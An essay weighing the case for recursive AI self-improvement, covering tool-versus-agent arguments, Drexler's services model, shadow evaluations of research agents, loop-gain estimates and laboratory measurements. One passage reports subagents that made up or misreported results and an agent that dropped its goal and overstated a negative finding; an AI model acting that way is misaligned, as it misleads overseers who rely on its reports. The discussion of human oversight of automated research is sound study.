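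Some of the successes would be hard to build on. Several agents achieved a perfect score on a puzzle task by writing a program that solved the puzzles, which let them replace trial-and-error learning with training on correct moves. This was a sensible choice, but no such program exists for AI research. Without that task, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 0.100 to 0.054. By August 2026, agents could sometimes, but not reliably, improve a training algorithm in an afternoon. Chi and colleagues did not test whether the resulting models were better at improving the next one.

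### Whether a system needs a model of itself

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement without human help only if it can also represent and simulate its own workings. They call this requirement the introspection threshold.

The idea comes from von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build machines. He noticed that a factory is usually more complicated than its products, yet living things have descendants as complex as themselves or more so. He thought that there must be a critical level of complexity below which each generation gets simpler. To show how a machine could avoid this, he imagined one with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three:

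1. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, without interpreting it.
2. The constructor reads one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can now repeat the process.

A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that a program can do something similar with its own code. Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version:

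new code = M(V(simulation of own code for T steps))

Here V is the evaluation and M makes the changes. The limit T ensures that the simulation ends. The new program can then change itself in the same way.

One paper proves that a self-contained program able to direct changes to every part of itself must have two parts, a working body and a description of that body. It also argues that today's language models have only partial access to their own workings and so cannot direct changes to every part of themselves.

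The proof covers less than the conjecture might suggest, because a system can improve without being able to change every part of itself. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read the code of their scaffolds but treated the language model as a black box. In AIDE², one agent proposed changes to another, so it needed to understand that other agent rather than itself. Claude Opus 4.7 had presumably learned much of what it knew about agents from written sources.

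Von Neumann's machine also suggests that designs can improve without foresight. Its copier doesn't understand the tape, and nothing in the machine predicts what a change to the tape would do. If random errors alter the description of an additional part, the descendants will inherit the alteration, and those that work better can leave more descendants. Zhang and colleagues describe this process themselves. Biological evolution produced the human brain through variation and selection, without a model of the result.

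Blind variation is slow, however. AIDE² tested about 12 rewrites a day, and seven of 99 succeeded. If only one random edit in a million were an improvement, finding the first one at 12 tests a day would take about 220 years. EURISKO's largely uninformed edits to its own control code always caused bugs. A system therefore doesn't strictly need a model of what it is changing, but it will usually need one to make progress in a reasonable time.

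Developers use a middle way to change weights. For each weight, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. This is far more efficient than random change, but it doesn't depend on understanding what the weights do, and the engineers who run it have little idea what most of them do.

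## Whether the process needs an agent that chooses its own problems

People decided what each of these systems should improve. Karpathy told the agent in autoresearch to lower one measure of error, and Weco's engineers chose the tasks AIDE² used to score its research agents. The fifth premise of the affirmative case is that a system could do without such direction. Recursive self-improvement doesn't strictly require that independence, but if people had to direct every round, a search system couldn't start the process alone, and the people might limit how fast it went.

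A system can depend on people in two different ways, to act on its answers and to decide what it should work on. A self-driving car drives without help but goes where its passenger asks. An agent can likewise pursue a goal over many steps without having chosen it, so giving a search system the ability to act would not give it the ability to choose good problems.

### Tools that answer and agents that act

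Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the best-known distinction between tools and agents in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this distinction. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky also classed Google Search as a tool.

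He described a tool and an agent as programs that begin in the same way:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the existing data D.
2. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user. An agent carries out A.

Karnofsky thought programmers could keep these steps separate in almost any software, so even a very intelligent system could remain a tool. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

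He was writing about safety, but his description also fits a search system in a laboratory. Suppose researchers ask it how to train a better model, and it finds and ranks several published methods. They try the top one, find that it works, and use the new model to build a better search system. The laboratory as a whole would then be improving recursively, although the search system had only answered questions. Researchers would still have to test and implement the methods.

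### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argues that this arrangement is unstable because agents get more done than tools and also learn better, so users of tools will lose out to users of agents.

The argument about getting more done rests on Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a share h of the time and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

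overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

The speed-up stays below 1/h however large s becomes. Branwen's example is a share-trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay, so better software can never make it more than twice as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to a search system in a laboratory. Suppose a research project takes 20 days, of which the researchers spend four looking things up, ten writing code and running experiments, and six deciding what to try and judging the results. A search system that answered instantly would save four days and make the laboratory 1.25 times as fast. If it could also write the code and run the experiments instantly, the project would take six days and the laboratory would be 3.3 times as fast. Researchers trying to work faster would soon want the system to run experiments, and after that only their own judgement would be left to speed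 up.

Keeping people involved can also make the results worse. Branwen gives the example of advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for the argument, though, because the rules already define what counts as winning.

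Branwen's argument about learning is that Karnofsky's tool takes the existing data as given, whereas an agent can choose what to find out next. Suppose training fails whenever a certain setting between 0 and 1 exceeds some unknown limit. With an archive of past runs whose settings were picked at random, it would take about 2,000 runs to narrow the limit to a range a thousandth wide. A system that can start its own runs would need only ten, because it could try 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and continue halving the range with each run.

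Branwen's example from AI is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games and reached about professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that the records did not contain. Branwen writes that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because it only gives its best guess from the data it has.

A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone asks a planning tool how best to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to let the tool do the work. A laboratory that asks its search system how to speed up research could get the same answer, though the staff would still have to agree to it.

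Branwen's prediction has held up well. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all test their own proposals, and none would have got far if a person had had to run every test. But the essay uses "agent" very broadly. Branwen counts a neural network's attention to one part of its input as an action. Always testing the midpoint, a rule that takes one line of code, would also qualify. That rule chooses experiments but not what they are about. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to expect a self-improving system to choose its own experiments, but a much weaker reason to expect it to choose its own goals.

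Branwen adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. He admits that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting is worthwhile. That is a large assumption in AI research, where one bad decision can waste a week of computing time.

### Improvement through separate services

A process can also be recursive without any part of it improving itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI research as a collection of services, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none requires competence at everything. As developers automate more of them, AI progress could speed up without obvious limit, even if no single system modifies itself.

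The loop might run as follows:

1. A design service finds a better type of neural network.
2. Developers train a network of this type to write code.
3. The new code-writing service makes training faster.
4. Faster training lets the design service test more networks.

Google's use of AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training is already a small loop of this kind.

Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives several reasons for expecting this arrangement rather than a self-modifying agent. Treating all of AI research as one agent doesn't simplify it, because the agent would still have to do all the same tasks. Separate components are easier to test and replace. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies of a system, use it to build an improved version centrally, and check that version before they install it everywhere. This usually works better than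 letting each copy alter itself.

Drexler sketches an automated design service in which one component turns a request into a specification and another generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. The service then indexes successful designs in a shared library for later projects to build on. A search system could run that library, and a good one would make every later project quicker. But other components would produce the specification, the candidates and the scores, so search would be one service among several.

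The scheme also offers an answer to Branwen's worry that people slow the process down. Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement: participation (doing some of the work inside the research loop), guidance (setting objectives and assessing results) and monitoring (watching for signs of danger). Participation can delay the loop, but he argues that guidance and monitoring can take place outside it, so people could keep control of a fast process without holding it up.

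Whether this works depends on whether the next round has to wait for the person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude was producing code faster than people could check it. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law. If code can't go into use until someone approves it, the reviewer is participating in Drexler's sense, rather than only giving guidance. A laboratory could let the code through and check it later, but it would be building on mistakes in the meantime.

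Drexler's argument does not show that research judgement is unnecessary, because something still has to decide which services work on what. He expects management components to do this, trained partly on people's assessments of the results. He may well be right that no single agent needs all the abilities involved, but either those components or the people who train them must still be able to tell a promising line of research from a poor one.

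Drexler was probably wrong about how specialised the parts would be. By 2026 one general model could read papers, write code, run experiments and review drafts, so a laboratory could use copies of it for most of the roles in his scheme. That makes it easier to test whether such a model can also do the remaining job, working out for itself how to answer a question.

### Two unpublished questions

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the parts of research that come before there is a number. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent could not look up the answer,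 and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

They used two questions, one from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and one from a group at the University of Toronto. The first was whether developers could break down a language model's "persona", a stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The second was how to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when the model had become less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers.

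For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, additional credit for experiments on rented processors, its own computer and full access to the web. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It could hand work to copies of itself and send drafts to four AI reviewers, one of which was a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. People intervened three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts.

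The authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Model credit used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

Both graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had falsified results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught them every time.

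The agents went wrong when their early results were disappointing. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw mildly positive results and settled on it after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and rejected each based on small tests, mostly with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again, it changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal.

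Viet Nguyen, the Toronto author who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because six failures don't show that a seventh attempt would fail. The agent had also built a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions. It beat two existing methods on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The agents had plenty of warning, because the copy that reviewed the papers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. In its last review of the TabPFN paper, it objected, much as Nguyen did, that six failed signals did not prove there was nothing to find. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed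 that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

This is useful evidence about the affirmative case because the same agent, in the same week, was good at finding what others had written and bad at deciding what to do about its own results, two abilities that usually go together. A better index would hardly have helped the TabPFN agent, because it lacked the judgement to see that its tests were too weak to justify giving up. It already knew the literature well enough to start with sensible ideas, had a written account of its main mistake, and had most of its budget left.

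The separation isn't entirely clear-cut. The finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work and cited far fewer sources than the originals, so the agents were better at collecting literature than at using it. A defender of the affirmative view could also point out that the AI reviewers spotted the central faults. If a model can recognise poor research from what it has read, developers might be able to train another model to avoid producing it. Kirgis and colleagues take this possibility seriously. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper or rejected any paper they were given.

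Kirgis and colleagues also tried something close to self-improvement. After two pilot runs went badly, they gave the records to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and asked it to improve the scaffold. The model was supposed to correct the agents' judgement, but it repeated one of their errors by making sweeping changes based on a single example. None of the changes seemed to address the underlying problems.

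### How little two cases can show

An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail on both of two questions 25% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, two failures can't rule out any success rate below about 78%. Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, Codex. That agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset, but it made many of the same mistakes and used up its whole budget in just over two days. The rerun makes it less likely that the scaffold was to blame, but the evidence still covers only two questions.

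The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. Some of the organisers had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. They disclosed this, along with the reviews and other records. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report instead that six days had not been enough. No one gave a human researcher the same question, money and deadline. The original authors took months, so a person might also have produced something unpublishable in a week.

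The acceptance standard is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the level needed for acceptance, and the logs are more informative than the scores. In every run, the agent gave up on ideas too quickly or tested them too weakly, which would be worth knowing even if one of the papers had been accepted.

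The result's importance for recursive self-improvement is less clear. Autoresearch found about 20 lasting improvements by testing one small change after another, without having to decide which questions were interesting. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research rather than on this kind of work. An agent could do without the judgement these agents lacked if measurable improvements are enough to keep the process going, but if those run out, someone will have to find new directions. Mathematics is a poor guide here because it is clear in advance what would settle a conjecture, whereas the TabPFN agent had to work out for itself what would count as good evidence.

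Both developers have since released stronger models, so the result describes the systems of mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have better access to their own research than outsiders do, and in 2026 two of them published measures of how much of that research their AI systems do. The measures use different definitions, and in both, people choose the problems.

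In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. An error that the models share could therefore affect both the work and the score.

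Even a perfectly accurate index of this kind would not measure independence. If Claude led every task in a laboratory while people chose the projects and decided when to stop them, the index could reach 100% without Claude ever choosing a problem. Supervision is also hard to judge from the share of the work. A supervisor who spends one hour of a 40-hour week on a project and stops it from going in the wrong direction may contribute more than that share of the time suggests.

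Another of Anthropic's figures measures something closer to research judgement. According to gentic.news, the company compared its models' choice of the next step in research sessions with the human researcher's choice. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. How much this means depends on which sessions Anthropic picked and how it decided which step was better. But the figure is compatible with the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents often made reasonable local corrections and failed to reconsider the project as a whole. The gentic.news summary also lists choosing problems and recognising dead ends as the things people were still better at.

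In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, the company said that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to intervene.

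An intern of this kind is compatible with the failures in the shadow evaluations, because OpenAI's definition covers tasks that someone has already defined well, while Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose questions that nobody had broken down into such tasks. A laboratory with many good interns still needs someone to tell them what to do. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would test the fifth premise more directly.

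*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an outside assessment in October for the research organisation RAND, reached a similar view. It found that AI systems were already automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. That finding covers only disclosed systems, and according to the same paper, no developer systematically reports how much of its research is automated. Nor do developers report how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from the systems' own ideas. Without that last figure, outsiders can't tell whether an AI system is proposing the important changes or only carrying them out.

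On this evidence, the fifth premise is false of the systems that developers have described, and there is even less reason to believe it of a system that only searches. This counts against the claim that such a system could start the process alone, but not against a recursive process that people direct. In June 2026 Anthropic described a future in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic saw itself on this path. Anthropic treated full recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario.

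Directing research may also become harder to distinguish from carrying it out. People at Google DeepMind chose the goal of improving Gemini, but if the agents that control some of its computing power decide which hypotheses to test, they are already choosing problems within that goal.

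## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The sixth premise of the affirmative case is that each round of improvement makes the next one easier. Otherwise, a laboratory could find, test and adopt one improvement after another and still need as much work for the hundredth as for the first. Tools for organising information provide a long record on this question, because people have been building them, and using them to build better ones, since the 1960s.

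### Engelbart's bootstrapping strategy

Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute wanted computers to help people with every part of their intellectual work, from finding a document to rearranging an argument. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, in which a change to one part could open up changes in the others. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He also imagined an easier tool to write with, a machine that would let people cut and paste passages and so try out ideas in rough form.

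His strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was for the team to be the first to use the tools it built. Since the team's work was building tools, each tool should help it build the next one sooner. Engelbart later distinguished between an organisation's ordinary work, its efforts to improve that work, and its efforts to get better at improving. The third is close to recursive self-improvement, with people as part of the system.

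In December 1968 the team demonstrated its system in San Francisco. It had a mouse, links between documents, and shared files that two people in different places could edit while talking over video. Hardly anyone else had anything like it, but the team did not pull ahead of everyone else. During the 1970s several members left for Xerox's new research centre, and the institute eventually sold the system.

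Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps them to itself, and grows until it can outcompete everyone. Engelbart's laboratory looked like a real candidate, since it had hypertext and shared documents decades before most offices. In 2008 Hanson asked why it hadn't grown this way. His answer was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which come from a large community. A small team with an excellent text editor still needs other people to invent cheap chips, better screens and most of the software that makes the editor worth having.

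### Loop gain

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky used the quantity k from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission in a reactor causes. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was about 1.0006, so the reaction grew. If k had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away. For self-improvement, k is the loop gain, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes.

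Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler can process its own source code, but normally this helps only once, because the new version makes the same changes as the old one in less time. Suppose, however, that the compiler always runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation. A faster version would then try more of them. If the speed-up it finds is proportional to its own speed, and the first pass gives 20%, then

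speed of the next version = 1 + 0.2 × speed of this version

With k at 0.2 and the original running at speed 1, the total gain is 20% after one pass, 24% after two and 24.8% after three. It approaches a limit of 0.2 / (1 − 0.2), or 25%. Each version is better at producing the next, so the process is recursive, but further passes soon add almost nothing.

More generally, if k stays the same and the gains simply add up,

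total gain = first gain × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

When k is below 1, the gains add up to the first gain divided by 1 − k. The table uses a first gain of 10%.

| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 159% | No limit |

The sixth premise therefore needs only a k above zero, whereas an intelligence explosion needs k to stay at 1 or above. Values between 0 and 1 still matter a great deal. With a k of 0.9, people would have to keep supplying new ideas, but each idea would end up worth ten times as much as it would on its own.

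Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think that k was small for Engelbart's team. One was hidden labour. Most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the computer did not help with. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%.

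The other reason was that the team produced only part of the progress it relied on. If a team produces only 1% of the advances that go into its tools, making it 50% more productive speeds up those advances by 0.5%. Applying both corrections to the expected 20% gain would shrink it to 0.02%.

Hanson objected that office workers with modern computers must be far more than 10% more productive than those of the 1950s. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of some tasks, such as difficult integrals, but said that an improvement counts towards k only if it is used to make better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind without the mouse, and pointed out that some programmers still preferred an old text editor.

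These percentages are illustrative, since nobody measured how much Engelbart's tools sped up his team's work. The two explanations overlap, because a community that supplies thousands of insights also produces 99% of the progress, but they lead to different expectations about AI. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to do the hidden labour itself could take over more and more of the outside world's share, which would raise k. If Hanson is right that progress consists of many small insights, one system would need to reproduce the work of a whole community before it could pull ahead.

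### The web as the improving tool

Readers of the debate objected that Engelbart's tool did take over the world, though not under Engelbart's control. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous generation, and they share their results over networks. If the improving system is the whole economy, including its computers and the web, it produces nearly all of its own inputs, and Yudkowsky's point about shares no longer applies.

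This is a reasonable way to draw the boundary, and it gives the sixth premise a much larger test. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers helped engineers design better computers, but not by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the problems.

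The web is a more direct test of tools that organise information. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, as businesses adopted computers and the web, and fell back after about 2004. Official statistics miss much of the value of free services such as search, so they may understate the benefit. But search engines kept improving after 2004. If each improvement in access to information had made the next advance easier by enough to sustain the process, productivity growth should have kept rising.

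Search alone should run out of gains, because speeding it up can save only the time spent searching. In the earlier example of a 20-day research project, even instant search made the laboratory only 1.25 times as fast. Search might yield larger gains by leading researchers to ideas they would otherwise have missed, but they would still have to test those ideas.

### A catalogue that gets easier to search

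Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a definition of recursion in terms of work instead of speed. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

1. The current system helps to produce its successor, so that changing some part of it would change how the successor comes about.
2. The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information.

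If W(s, g) is the least work that system s needs to make an improvement of size g, the simpler version of the second condition is

W(successor, g) < W(producer, g)

Each improvement has to be measured relative to the system that makes it. Otherwise any better system would appear to be better at improving, because it starts closer to a fixed target. Sunehag reserves the term recursive improvement for gains that continue over several generations. AIDE²'s ignition test was meant to measure something similar, and showed no clear advantage for the improved agent.

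Sunehag's example of recursive gain is a search procedure that organises data as it works. It looks for a word, written in binary digits, in an unordered catalogue. It divides the entries by their first digit, then divides the group that contains the word by the second digit, and so on. It keeps the groups it sets aside.

Suppose the catalogue holds 1,024 words. The first search inspects 1,024 entries, then 512, then 256, and so on, for a total of about 2,050. If the next word is in the group of 512 that the first search set aside, finding it takes about 1,020 inspections. If the word after that is in the set-aside group of 256, finding it takes about 510. In Sunehag's version, if the first division of a round is undone, the next round takes as many inspections as that one did, so the reduction comes from the index the system has just built.

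A system that only finds and organises information meets a strict definition of recursive gain, which supports the view that recursive self-improvement needs nothing more. But the gains end when the catalogue is in order, and they depend on requests arriving in a suitable sequence. The procedure also never finds a better way to divide a catalogue. Sunehag proves more generally that if the first improvement takes w₀ steps, the work for an improvement of the same size can fall at most w₀ − 1 times, since each reduction saves at least one step. To keep gaining, a system has to make larger improvements or draw on more information.

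### How strong the loop is

Economists have tried to estimate the strength of the loop for AI development as a whole. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers, chips or data. Slightly simplified, their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

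return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

This product corresponds to k. The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold improvement in algorithms has added about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. Self-improvement therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

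Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has actually raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that a later model made them about four times as productive. If 16 points brought a fourfold gain, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That gives a k of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add about 4%, and k would be about 0.3.

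The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, but their calculation uses only one, a tripling each year. The table shows what that estimate and two higher ones would imply if nothing else changed.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per point | Would 9% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
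| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 13% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, whereas the threefold estimate covers only its initial training on text. But laboratories have also recently put much more computing power into research, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore better at showing which numbers matter than at showing whether k is above or below 1. If k is below 1 in this model, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year unless somebody adds people or chips.

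In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, the futurist Ramez Naam was more pessimistic. He estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would correspond to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Without human intervention, its models finished 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. On a standard set of coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours.

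These figures show how much human attention AI research still took in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about k, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still make its user much faster.

### Has progress doubled in speed?

A cruder test is whether the pace of progress has doubled. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its own pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the figure for a later model, Haiku, was about 1.7.

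On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier ones because it included unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

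This supersedes the September finding and Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration yet. But the evidence is hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its broader estimate, which allows for such problems, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

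Even a reliable doubling would not show that k is above 1. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved research again, progress would double in speed and stay there. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require the pace to keep rising while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, but Anthropic's resources were growing quickly. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics' point that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses this objection, because laboratories also use chips to run experiments and AI researchers.

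Sunehag's definition helps explain how both observations could be true. Progress can speed up in calendar time even though each comparable improvement takes more work, as long as more people and machines are working at once. Under that definition, even fast progress of this kind is not recursive improvement.

### Why plentiful ideas are not enough

An AI system that produces ten times as many good ideas does not make a laboratory ten times as fast, because the laboratory still has to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, and the rest into experiments and other training that never reached a product. If the number of chips stays the same, so does the number of experiments of a given size. Extra ideas then help only by giving researchers more to choose from, as in Weitzman's model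 of growth.

Sunehag gives a simple lower bound on how long a project takes:

time ≥ the larger of (human work / human rate) and (machine work / machine rate)

Suppose a project needs ten days of human work and six of machine work, and the two can overlap completely. The project takes ten days. If AI agents reduce the human work to one day but raise the machine work to eight, the project takes eight days, even though the researchers have become ten times as productive. Speeding up the human work further would not shorten the project.

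Some delays don't shrink with more chips, either. If a laboratory needs a three-month training run to find out whether a new model is better at research, and can't start the next model until then, it can complete at most four generations a year. A 10% improvement each time would compound to 46% a year. Small experiments can shorten the wait, but they may mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so a small test could miss some of the most valuable changes.

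Automated researchers also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. The main attempt to measure that, described by Cunningham and colleagues, was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, compute is the bottleneck.

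A loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the resources, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even a hundredfold improvement in that process would less than double the overall efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, but some of these tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can't get more than twice as fast.

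A loop can improve AI's ability to do AI research without improving much else. Tests of new algorithms can run entirely inside a data centre, unlike tests of drugs or factories. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that contact with the real world is slow and has to happen one step at a time, which limits the gains from automated research. This is a better argument against a rapid rise in general ability than against recursive self-improvement itself, since better algorithms are enough to keep the narrower loop going.

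### Signs that the loop is strengthening

The k of 0.6 is an average over two years, and there is good reason to think k has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, models that could hardly help with research. A one-point gain on the capability index may therefore raise research productivity more now than it did in 2025.

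More direct evidence comes from the tasks that models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because an agent can write a long program where a short one would do.

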